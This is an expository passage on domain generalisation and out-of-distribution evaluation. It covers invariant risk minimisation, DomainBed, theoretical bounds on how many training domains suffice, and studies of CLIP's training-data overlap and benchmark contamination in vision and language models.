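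Smoothness alone would not make the cat classifier generalise. "Cat XOR colour" is the polynomial $a + b - 2ab$, which is as smooth as $a$ and equals $a$ whenever $b = 0$. The theorem of Adcock and colleagues avoids this problem because every coordinate varies in their training data. If the pixel had varied in the photos, the training labels would have distinguished the two functions.

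## Learning from several domains for an unseen one

One way to get training photos with both red and yellow pixels is to collect them from several cameras. Domain generalisation means learning from several training domains, here the cameras, for a target domain not seen in training. Training examples usually come with domain labels, but the learner gets no data from the target domain, not even unlabelled inputs. The tissue-slide dataset is an example, with training slides from three hospitals and test slides from another.

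### Average and worst-case objectives

One formal version treats domains as random. A meta-distribution $\mathcal{P}$ assigns a probability to every domain, and the training and test domains are independent draws from it. The goal is a low expected error on a new domain:

$$\min_{h \in H}\ \mathbb{E}_{D \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[\varepsilon_D(h)\right].$$

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead starts from a set $\mathcal{G}$ of possible domains and considers only the worst of them:

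$$\min_{h \in H}\ \max_{D \in \mathcal{G}}\ \varepsilon_D(h).$$

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) gives a toy example of how average error across domains can differ from error on the worst domain. One function has an error of 30% on every domain. Another has an error of 0% on half the domains and 50% on the rest. The second has the lower average, 25%, but on half the domains it may be no better than a coin toss. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools all the training examples and minimises their average error, would choose the second function. That choice may suit a company that sells one classifier to many hospitals, but it is bad for patients at the hospitals where the classifier is wrong half the time.

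Dwork and colleagues use an objective between these two. They set a tolerable error $\tau$ and minimise the share of domains on which the function's error exceeds it, $\Pr_{D \sim \mathcal{P}}[\varepsilon_D(h) > \tau]$. This prevents a few very unusual domains from determining the choice of function, as they can under the worst-case objective.

### Invariant risk minimisation

The learner has data only from the training domains, so we need some reason to expect that what works there will work elsewhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes looking for relationships that stay the same across the training domains. Its motivating example is a classifier for cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, so a network may learn to recognise grass and then miss a cow on a beach. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country's photographs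 and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that grass is not part of what makes something a cow. Developers usually shuffle data from different sources together, which removes this information.

They work through a case with two numerical features. In each domain,

$$X_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1),$$

where $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The task is to predict $Y$. $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect of it, as a symptom is of a disease. There are two training domains, with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. The possible test domains include any change in how $X_1$ and $X_2$ arise.

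ERM gives $X_1$ a weight of about 0.06 and $X_2$ a weight of about 0.94. Its average squared error on the training data is then about 0.94, compared with 15 when predicting from $X_1$ alone, so using the symptom $X_2$ greatly reduces training error. But in a domain where something else fixes $X_2$ at a million, ERM predicts values around 940,000, while the error from predicting with $X_1$ alone doesn't change.

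Minimising the worst error over the training domains doesn't help. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training domains' errors. In this case, every such average gives $X_2$ a coefficient between 0.91 and 0.95. Other methods look for features with the same distribution in every domain. They would reject $X_1$, whose variance doubles from one domain to the other.

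The best weights for predicting $Y$ do reveal the difference between the features:

| Features used | Best weights when $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Best weights when $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only $X_1$ has the same best weight in both domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) turns this into a general rule. It splits a model into a representation $\Phi$, which computes features, and a classifier $w$, which predicts from them, and requires a single $w$ to be optimal in every training domain at once:

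$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training domain } e,$$

where $R^e$ is the expected loss in domain $e$. A representation that ignores the input also meets the constraint here, since the best prediction is then 0 in both domains, but the loss term rules it out.

The constraint is hard to enforce in a neural network because it contains a separate optimisation for each domain. The practical version, IRMv1, lets $\Phi$ make the whole prediction and adds a penalty:

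$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2.$$

The gradient measures how quickly the loss in a domain would change if we multiplied every prediction by a number slightly different from 1. If predictions are systematically too large in one domain and too small in another, the penalty is positive. The developer chooses $\lambda$, the penalty's weight. In the toy case, the only linear predictors with zero penalty are $X_1$ and the constant 0.

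For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across enough sufficiently different training domains implies invariance across all possible domains. With $d$ input dimensions and a representation of rank $r$, their theorem requires roughly $d - r + d/r$ training domains. That is three in the toy case, where two are enough, but the number grows with $d$. They could not prove a similar result for non-linear models.

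### Where invariance falls short

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) has a sharper result for a linear model of the data. If the training domains outnumber the spurious features, IRM finds exactly the best invariant predictor. Otherwise, IRM relies on the spurious features, and a classifier that uses only those features can have a lower training loss than the invariant one. Images may contain many spurious features, such as stain, scanner and lighting, but the tissue-slide dataset has only three training hospitals. For non-linear models, the paper constructs a predictor that nearly satisfies the penalised objective and behaves almost exactly like the invariant one in training, but its accuracy is almost zero when the spurious correlations reverse.

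Adding more domains doesn't always fix IRMv1, the practical version of IRM. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives an example with two yes-or-no features. One agrees with the label 90% of the time in every domain, while the other agrees 80% of the time in one training domain and 75% in another. Those two domains are enough for the ideal form of IRM to identify the stable feature. But when the classifier is restricted to a single number, as in IRMv1, the method relies on the unstable feature even more than ERM does. Adding more domains doesn't change the solution, however many are added, if the unstable feature agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each. According to *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), IRMv1 can also approximate IRM poorly when each domain has too few examples.

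IRM can't resolve the original photo example either. If every photo in every training domain has a red pixel, "cat" and "cat XOR colour" are both optimal in all of those domains, so both satisfy IRM's constraint.

### The expansion function

Invariance across the training domains is useful only if it carries over to the others. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, make this link into an explicit assumption. They take a feature $\phi$ to be any single number computed from the input, and define two quantities. Its variation over a set of domains $\mathcal{E}$ is the largest change in its distribution, for a fixed label, from one domain to another:

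$$V(\phi, \mathcal{E}) = \max_y \sup_{e, e' \in \mathcal{E}} \rho\big(P(\phi^e \mid y),\, P(\phi^{e'} \mid y)\big),$$

where $\rho$ is a distance between distributions, such as total variation. Its informativeness $I(\phi, \mathcal{E})$ measures how well it separates the labels. For each pair of labels, they take the distance between the feature's two distributions in the domain where that distance is smallest, then average over the pairs.

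An expansion function $s$ limits how much the variation can grow outside the training domains. It must be increasing, at least as large as its input, and approach 0 as its input does. A problem is learnable if some such $s$ and some threshold $\delta$ satisfy

$$V(\phi, \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}) \le s\big(V(\phi, \mathcal{E}_{\text{train}})\big) \quad \text{for every feature with } I(\phi, \mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}) \ge \delta.$$

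If $s(x) = 3x$, for example, an informative feature whose distribution differs by at most 0.02 between the training hospitals differs by at most 0.06 between any two hospitals. When all domains are identical, $s(x) = x$ works. In the photo example, no $s$ works if "cat XOR colour" counts as a feature, because it separates the labels perfectly and has zero variation in training, but its values reverse when the pixel turns yellow. Whether a suitable $s$ exists therefore depends on which features we allow, and allowing more can make a problem harder to learn in this sense but never easier.

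For a model whose last layer is linear, Ye and colleagues prove that the worst loss over all domains exceeds the worst loss over the training domains by at most a constant times $s(V)$. $V$ is the largest variation of any weighted sum of the model's features, with the weights scaled to unit length. They also construct problems in which the gap is at least a constant times $s(V)$, so in general the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

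To look for an expansion function in real data, they plotted about two million features from thousands of networks trained on Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in four styles. Some uninformative features varied little in training but a lot elsewhere. For features with informativeness of at least 0.15, an increasing function of the variation in training bounded the variation elsewhere. This suggests that an expansion function exists, but a finite plot cannot settle the question because the definition covers every possible feature and the limit as variation goes to zero. The plot also required data from the test domain, so a developer facing a new domain has to assume the expansion function $s$.

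### DomainBed

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, each tested with its own datasets, networks and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms, including ERM, under equal conditions. Its test suite, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, including PACS, whose four domains are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each domain in turn served as the unseen one. For every algorithm and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings of the hyperparameters, the choices a developer makes before training, such as $\lambda$ in IRMv1. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

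The usual held-out data for choosing among the 20 settings come from the wrong distribution, so DomainBed uses three selection rules. Training-domain validation picks the model with the best accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation holds out each training domain in turn and picks the setting with the best average accuracy across the held-out domains. The "oracle" rule uses labelled data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't regard it as a valid benchmark, but it gives some idea of how much could be gained from better selection.

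Five of the algorithms had the following average accuracies, in percent, over the seven datasets. CORAL and MMD both make feature distributions similar across domains.

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | CORAL | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 63.9 | 64.7 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 | 69.1 | 69.4 |

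No algorithm beat ERM by more than one point under any rule. Their ERM also beat the best published averages on four of the datasets, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. They suspect that a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning explain this, and note that the same changes might improve the older methods. They also doubt that some of the datasets are realistic, since someone who wanted to classify cartoons would label a few.

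One large difference, on Colored MNIST, does not show in the averages. Arjovsky and colleagues designed this dataset of handwritten digits in two colours to test IRM. The label is whether the digit is below 5, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, so a classifier that uses only the shape can reach 75% accuracy. The colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third. Averaged over the three choices of test domain, ERM scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8% with training-domain validation, compared with 58.5% and 70.2% with oracle selection. IRM could therefore produce much better models than ERM here, but the usual selection rule, training-domain validation, did not select them, because a model that uses the colour does better on the training domains.

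Later work took up this problem. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) argues that spurious correlations in the validation data mislead the selection, and that DomainBed may therefore understate what special methods can do. Ye and colleagues tried subtracting a multiple of the features' average variation from validation accuracy. This raised accuracy on the unseen domain from 84.9% to 86.6% on PACS, from 67.1% to 68.1% on Office-Home and from 75.7% to 76.3% on a third dataset. These gains are modest, but they are similar in size to the differences between algorithms in DomainBed. (Pre-training on web data has since changed the comparison, because a supposedly unseen style may be common on the web.)

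### How many domains are enough

DomainBed's datasets have between three and six domains each. Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024) attribute DomainBed's results to this small number of domains in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*. For the average-case objective, they prove a lower bound that applies to every algorithm, even with unlimited examples from each training domain.

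In their hard case, all domains share the same $k$ inputs, and each domain draws its own label for each input, as if tossing a biased coin. The best single classifier predicts the likelier side of every coin. A million examples from one domain reveal how its coins landed, but provide no more tosses. With $E$ training domains, the expected error above that of the best classifier is, for some meta-distribution, at least

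$$c \cdot \min\left( \frac{k-1}{Eh},\ \sqrt{\frac{k-1}{E}} \right),$$

where $c$ is a constant and every coin's two probabilities differ by at least $h$. The theorem requires the VC dimension to be at least $k$ and $E$ to be at least the VC dimension. If the coins may be nearly fair, halving the excess error can take four times as many domains.

Wang and colleagues also trained on versions of Colored MNIST with more domains. ERM's accuracy rose from 67.0% with 4 domains to 72.8% with 12 and 74.4% with 192. IRM's rose from 55.0% with 4 to 72.9% with 192, still below ERM's, though the researchers used default settings for both. This test was easier than the original because they drew each training domain's colour correlation at random from the full range, which made colour uninformative on average, as it was in the test domain. The experiment supports the claim that more domains help when they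 are a fair sample. The lower bound concerns a worst-case meta-distribution, so it doesn't establish why algorithms fail on any particular dataset.

Dwork and colleagues ask how many domains are enough for a given hypothesis class and family of domains. They assume that some function in the class has error below $\tau - \alpha$ on every domain, where $\alpha$ is a margin. A set of domains is shattered if, for every way of dividing it in two, some function in the class has error below $\tau - \alpha$ on all the domains in one part and above $\tau$ on all the domains in the other. The domain shattering dimension $d$ is the size of the largest shattered set. It is analogous to the VC dimension, with domains in place of inputs.

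Their algorithm picks the function whose worst error over the $n$ training domains is smallest. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the share of domains on which this function's error exceeds $\tau$ is at most of order

$$\frac{d \log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The proof resembles the classical one and also uses an imaginary second sample, which here consists of domains. A lower bound for a slightly larger family of domains matches the upper bound up to a factor of $\log^2 n$.

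In the photo example, suppose that 10% of all cameras produce yellow pixels and the rest produce red ones, and that the class contains only "cat" and "cat XOR colour". The second function is always right for red cameras and always wrong for yellow ones, so the domain shattering dimension is 1. One yellow camera in the training set is enough to rule out the second function, and a random sample of 44 cameras includes at least one with 99% probability.

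The dimension is at most of order $\mathrm{VCdim}(H) \log(1/\alpha)$, so any class that is learnable in the classical sense is learnable here too. The dimension can also be far smaller than this bound. For example, it is 0 if every function in the class has a tolerable error on every domain, however complicated the class is.

The margin is essential to this result. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, study models that may return several labels, such as a list of possible diagnoses. A model fails on a domain if it omits some label too often when that label is correct. They use one threshold with no margin, and find that linear classifiers can then shatter any number of domains if the input has two or more dimensions. A finite number of domains is again enough if the inputs for each label follow a Gaussian distribution whose shape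 is the same in every domain, up to scale.

All these positive results assume that the training domains are a random sample from the meta-distribution, which is the i.i.d. assumption applied to domains instead of examples. Three Dutch hospitals are not a random sample of the world's hospitals. Similarly, if each length of addition problem is a domain, lengths of 2 to 15 digits are not a random sample of lengths that include 20.

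### Diversity among the domains

ERM sometimes does well with only a few training domains. Zheng and Teng (2026) argue in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* that how much the domains differ matters more than how many there are. They compared two pairs of Colored MNIST training domains, again testing on a domain where colour agreed with the label 10% of the time. When colour agreed with the label 90% and 80% of the time in training, ERM scored 28.3% and IRM 15.2%. With the more diverse pair, at 90% and 50%, IRM did better than ERM, scoring 57.4% against 49.5%.

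But the change also weakened the colour cue. Across both training domains together, colour agreed with the label 85% of the time in the narrow pair and 70% in the wide pair, less than the 75% for shape. ERM would have had less reason to use colour even if both domains had been at 70%, with no diversity between them. Zheng and Teng's theorem doesn't settle the matter, because it is false as stated. It covers any estimate a learner might return, including a fixed guess that is wrong in every domain.

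Their idea is easier to defend in the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$. The original training domains differ by a factor of two in $\sigma^2$, yet the ERM weight on $X_2$ is still 0.94. If $\sigma^2$ is instead 10 in both domains, and the noise in $X_2$ has variance 1 in one and 1,000 in the other, the weight falls to about 0.02. Diversity helps here because it makes the spurious feature unreliable in one training domain. A developer who wants a slide classifier to ignore stain would therefore do better to add one hospital with a very different stain than several with similar ones.

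### How many examples per domain

Most of these theorems assume plenty of data from each domain. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, proposes that the number of examples needed per domain falls in proportion to $1/E$ as the number of domains $E$ grows, down to a minimum that more domains cannot reduce. The theorem behind this claim fails when two domains have the same inputs and opposite labels. Each domain then has its own perfect classifier, but any single classifier is wrong half the time on average across the two, yet the bound goes to zero as the number of examples grows. Even a correct upper bound on the error would show only that some number of examples is enough, not that fewer would fail.

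The average-case objective has no such floor if the benchmark is the best single function. One papaya from each of 1,480 randomly chosen islands is an i.i.d. sample from the mixture of all islands, so the classical bound applies with one example per domain. But 1,480 papayas from one island provide only a single draw from the meta-distribution.

The threshold objective is more demanding because the learner must estimate the error on each training domain separately. Dwork and colleagues note that about $(\mathrm{VCdim}(H) + \log(n/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ examples per domain are enough to estimate every function's error on all $n$ domains to within $\varepsilon$. The examples needed per domain increase slowly with $n$, because all the estimates must be accurate at once. For the papaya rules at 99% confidence, going from 100 islands to 10,000 increases them by about a third, ignoring constants.

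## Measuring domain shift when models are trained on the web

DomainBed can test a network on an unseen style because its datasets have a few labelled domains. Nobody has such labels for hundreds of millions of images from the web. If a web-trained model recognises a sketch of a dog, it may have learned from photographs which features of a dog matter, or it may have trained on thousands of dog sketches. The difference matters to anyone using the model on inputs that are rare on the web, such as one hospital's tissue slides.

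In the cat-and-dog example, a classifier could score 100% on yellow photos either because its inductive bias favoured "cat" or because a few of its training photos had yellow pixels. The score would be evidence of extrapolation only in the first case.

### Test sets with natural shifts

Before web-scale training, researchers usually trained models on one known source and tested them on another. Koh and colleagues built the WILDS benchmark this way, using shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals for tissue slides, new camera locations for wildlife photographs, and later years for satellite images. With ordinary training, accuracy on tissue patches averaged 93.2% at the training hospitals and 70.3% at the test hospital.

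Tests of domain shift on everyday objects usually start from ImageNet. Several test sets keep its classes but change how the objects appear. ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches, ImageNet-R contains renditions such as paintings and cartoons, and ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions and from unusual angles.

A score on one of these sets is hard to interpret alone. A network that gets 40% of sketches right may generalise poorly to sketches, or it may be a weak classifier that gets only 45% of photographs right. We need to know what sketch accuracy to expect from a network with a given accuracy on photographs.

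### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, John Miller and colleagues found that this relationship is often very regular. They compared many models on pairs of test sets, one from the training distribution and one from a shifted distribution. After they rescaled each accuracy $a$ to $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function, the models lay close to a straight line. This held across architectures and training methods, both for variants of ImageNet and for the satellite and wildlife images in WILDS. A model with higher accuracy on the original test set usually had higher accuracy on the shifted one, by a predictable amount.

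The correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 images and for the tissue slides. The result for the slides is consistent with the variation between random seeds that Aguilar and colleagues found at a new hospital.

No theorem guarantees such a line in general. The regularity suggests that ordinary training on these datasets rarely produces two models that differ as much on shifted data as "cat" and "cat XOR colour" do. We can't predict from it whether a new dataset will behave like the satellite images or like the tissue slides.

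Where a line exists, it provides a baseline. Effective robustness, a measure that Rohan Taori and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a model's accuracy on the shifted test set minus the accuracy that the line predicts:

$$\mathrm{ER}(h) = \mathrm{acc}_{D'}(h) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{D}(h)\big), \qquad \beta(a) = \Phi\big(s\,\Phi^{-1}(a) + c\big).$$

Here $D$ is the original distribution and $D'$ is the shifted one. Researchers fit the slope $s$ and intercept $c$ to a set of ordinary models. For example, ImageNet-trained networks that get about 68% of ImageNet photographs right typically get about 14% of ImageNet-Sketch images right. A network with the same accuracy on photographs and 20% on sketches has an effective robustness of 6 percentage points. A larger network that improves on both test sets but stays on the fitted line has an effective robustness of zero.

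### CLIP and its training data

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was far above the line. It has an image network and a text network, trained together on captioned pictures so that each picture's representation ends up closer to that of its own caption than to those of other captions. CLIP can then classify a picture without further training on the classes, by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest.

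OpenAI compared its best CLIP model with a standard ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.2%. On ImageNet-Sketch, the classifier scored 25.2% and CLIP 60.2%.

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, including its use of language, its loss function and the size and variety of its training set. Alex Fang and colleagues varied these factors separately in 2022 and concluded that the training distribution was the main cause of CLIP's robustness, while the other factors contributed little. They did not establish which property of the distribution mattered.

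Effective robustness may be misleading for CLIP because it treats ImageNet as the training distribution, and CLIP was trained on a different one. A model that has trained on many sketches will do better on sketches than its accuracy on photographs predicts, even if it can't extrapolate.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found signs that web training data overlaps with a test set meant to be out of distribution. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, so they used LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, but of only 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. For ImageNet's own test photographs, the figures were 0.14% in LAION-400M and 2.67% in ImageNet's training set.

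CLIP also did better on test images that resembled its training images. It correctly classified 69% of sketches with a near-copy in LAION, but only 35% of those with no close match. The copies may not have caused this difference, since a sketch that people often repost may also be unusually clear. To test whether they did, the researchers had to remove the similar images and train again.

### Removing images that resemble the test

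They first removed duplicates within LAION, which left about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training set. Then, for each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet image and deleted every web image that was closer to the sketch than that one. This removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total, and left a collection no closer to any test sketch than ImageNet is.

Retraining on the remaining images cut accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%, while accuracy on ImageNet photographs stayed at about 68%. The linear trend for ImageNet-trained networks predicts about 14% on sketches at that accuracy on photographs. Effective robustness, the gap between actual and predicted accuracy, therefore fell only from roughly 36 points to roughly 31. Deleting images close to any of six test sets gave a similar result, 44.1% on sketches.

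Near-copies of the test images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. But the procedure removes only dog sketches that closely resemble a test sketch of a dog, and leaves other dog sketches and sketches of other animals. Mayilvahanan and colleagues said they were not measuring true out-of-distribution performance, because this would require deleting every training image in the test domain. They doubted that anyone could draw the domain's boundary. A photograph of a tattoo, for example, is partly a photograph and partly a drawing.

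### Removing a whole style

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sample contamination, where the training data contain copies of test images, from domain contamination, where they contain other images in the same style. The paper classes an image as natural if it keeps fine-grained texture, as a photograph does, and as a rendition if its textures are flat or simplified. A third category covers mixtures and unclear cases.

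They labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 12,000 images from existing test sets by hand, then trained classifiers to sort the rest. With strict settings, at least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION collection, or about 16 million images, were renditions. With a looser setting, the share was 13.9%. At least 6.4% of the pruned collection from the 2023 experiment, or about 12 million images, were still renditions.

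If 14% of the training images are renditions, then renditions are only about seven times as common in a test made up entirely of them as in training. The weight ratio may be smaller for particular kinds of rendition, but it need not be zero. Ordinary statistical learning could therefore explain much of CLIP's success without any extrapolation to a new style.

To test this, the researchers trained CLIP on 57 million images that their classifier had marked as natural. This model did much worse on renditions than CLIP trained on the full mixture. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance dropped to levels similar to those of ImageNet-trained models. The 2024 paper concludes that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization".

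This is good evidence that CLIP's robustness to renditions depends heavily on having seen renditions, but the experiment removed more than renditions. The natural-image classifier was so strict that it missed more than half of the natural images in its validation set, and the 57 million images also exclude mixed cases such as collages and photographs with large stylised elements. Losing these images may explain some of the drop in accuracy. Some renditions may also have remained, since the classifier's precision on the validation set was 98%. At that rate, roughly a million of the 57 million images may not be natural, and a few of those could be sketches.

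The filtering also showed that at least 5% of the images in several older test sets, including ImageNet-R, belonged to the wrong style. At least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images, about 5,000, were renditions. The classic experiment on photographs and sketches therefore never fully separated the two styles, although it separated them much better than the same experiment on web data.

### Sketches of cats, photographs of dogs

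The results of the two removal experiments are consistent if CLIP can combine what it learns about a style with what it learns about an object, which is called compositional generalisation. For example, a model that has seen sketches of cats and photographs of dogs might recognise a sketch of a dog. The 2023 experiment left this possible, while the 2024 experiment largely prevented it by removing the style altogether.

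Kempf and colleagues tested this directly by building the training sets themselves. They began with captioned images that were almost all photographs and covered every class. They then added images from DomainNet, which includes clip art, paintings, infographics, sketches and very simple doodles called "quickdraw". They always tested on the same set of sketches, from a fixed group of classes, and kept the training sets comparable in size.

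| Images added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of some of the other answer options | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of objects that are not answer options | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

Adding paintings, clip art and the other styles raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points without any added sketches. That is about 43% of the difference between the first row and the last, so some of the improvement carries over to a held-out style, but the rest required sketches. Sketches were also only partly held out, because clip art relies on outlines too. Quickdraw doodles have less in common with the other styles, and accuracy on them stayed poor even when the training set contained all the others.

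Adding training sketches of only some of the test classes gave slightly lower accuracy than adding no sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that when every training sketch shows one of a few classes, the model can learn the shortcut of assigning any sketch to those classes, and so misclassify sketches of the others. When they replaced these sketches with sketches of objects outside the test classes, accuracy rose to 36.9%. Without the other styles in the training data, the same replacement raised accuracy from 19.2% to 27.1%.

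This design separates coverage from extrapolation better than the web-scale experiments, because the researchers chose nearly everything the model saw. However, the models are far smaller and less accurate than those people use, though the pattern also appeared with larger caption datasets, other image networks and another loss function. A web collection could contain so many styles that very little remains as unfamiliar as quickdraw was here. We can't tell from these experiments whether a hospital's unusual stain is more like a sketch or a quickdraw doodle.

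### Choosing unfamiliar images by model score

Removal experiments are even harder with vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images. Most developers don't publish their training data, and few outsiders could afford to retrain the models. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tries to find unfamiliar test items without access to the training data.

One benchmark uses images with labelled objects from four public datasets of everyday and street scenes. CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, score how well each object's name matches its image. An object counts as out-of-distribution if its score is very low or if the name of something else scores higher. A cup half hidden behind a laptop might qualify. Objects flagged by only one model go into a "simple" set, and those flagged by both go into a "hard" set. People then check samples of the results. The benchmark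 has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an image contains a given object.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 91.95% of the ordinary questions correctly, 73.37% of the simple set and 65.13% of the hard set, where guessing would give 50%. Google's Gemini fell from 91.12% to 63.54%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's score on the hard set to 73.45%, but it lowered GPT-4o's score on the ordinary questions to 78.13%. All ten models are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

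The method selects items on which two image models, CLIP and BLIP-2, do badly, and other image models do badly on them too. Lin and colleagues tried other scoring models, which changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points, so the result doesn't depend on peculiarities of those two. But an object can be hard to recognise because it is small or partly hidden, even if the training data contain many such objects.

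They do offer separate evidence for open models. They applied the same selection rule to the training images of COCO, one of the four datasets, and looked at 50 models whose published training data include COCO. For each flagged object, they checked whether any of the image's captions or other annotations in the model's training data mentioned the object. They could be confident that at most 5% of the flagged objects were mentioned for 49 of the 50 models, and at most 2% for 27 of them.

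From this they infer that the items would be out-of-distribution for at least 89% of comparable models. That calculation treats the models as independent draws, although the 50 include seven sizes of one model, InternVL2.5. More fundamentally, the check covers only one image at a time, so a model whose training data never described the cup in this picture may still have been trained on descriptions of half-hidden cups in thousands of others.

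For closed models, the argument is circular. Lin and colleagues treat a fall in accuracy similar to that of the open models as a sign that the items are out-of-distribution, so the same fall can't also be evidence of how closed models handle such items. *OODBench* identifies kinds of object that models often missed, but it doesn't establish that those objects were rare in training.

### Language models and reworded test questions

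Near-duplicates are a problem in text too. Developers often search their training data for strings of words that also occur in a test and delete the matches, but this doesn't catch reworded questions. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a model with 13 billion parameters on reworded test questions, and it scored about as well as GPT-4, then a far stronger model. They also found that two public training datasets overlapped with 8% to 18% of a popular programming test.

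Writing new questions avoids this problem. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new school mathematics problems to match a well-known set in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones or close variants. The strongest models showed little or no drop.

A fresh test of this kind separates memorised answers from skill at that type of problem. It doesn't test extrapolation, because the new questions are meant to come from the same distribution as the old ones. In classical theory's terms, it replaces a test set that may have leaked into the training data with a clean one. A model that passes may still have trained on a vast number of similar school problems, and we can't infer from its score how it would do on research problems.

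Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, look inside the model for signs that a text is unfamiliar. They acknowledge that truly out-of-distribution data are hard to define for a model with such broad training, so they start with a small model of 25 million parameters whose training data they know. It was trained from scratch on simple machine-written children's stories, which should contain no typing errors, so any misspelled word should be new to it.

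The researchers observed the effect with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the first network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The description needed more features as they misspelled more words, and nearly 30% more when every word contained an error.

They then added typing errors to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With errors in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model. The number of active features in Llama also rose.

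Only the small model provides a clean case of out-of-distribution input, because the larger ones were trained on the web, which is full of typing errors. The larger models' lower scores show that they are sensitive to misspelling, which is a practical problem whatever its cause. They may have memorised some of the MMLU questions, which the errors then made harder to recognise. The feature count doesn't show whether the misspelled prompts are out of distribution for Llama either. Suresh and colleagues used an autoencoder for Llama that was trained on a collection of chats, so a high count may mean that a prompt is unlike those chats, not that it is unlike Llama's much larger training data.

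### Right once and right every time

If nobody can say which inputs are unfamiliar, one alternative is to test whether a model consistently gives the right answer when small details change. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 432 of the questions are private, which makes them hard to train on.

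The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions were grouped into families of four variants, and with four tries and credit for any success, these five models solved every family. But when a family counted only if the model answered all four variants correctly on every try, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

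The strict score requires all sixteen answers in a family to be right, from four tries at each of four variants. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would achieve this in only about 61% of families. The best models did much better, so their errors must be concentrated in a minority of families. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the models. According to Rojas, the most common errors were misjudging position, direction or a path through an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%).

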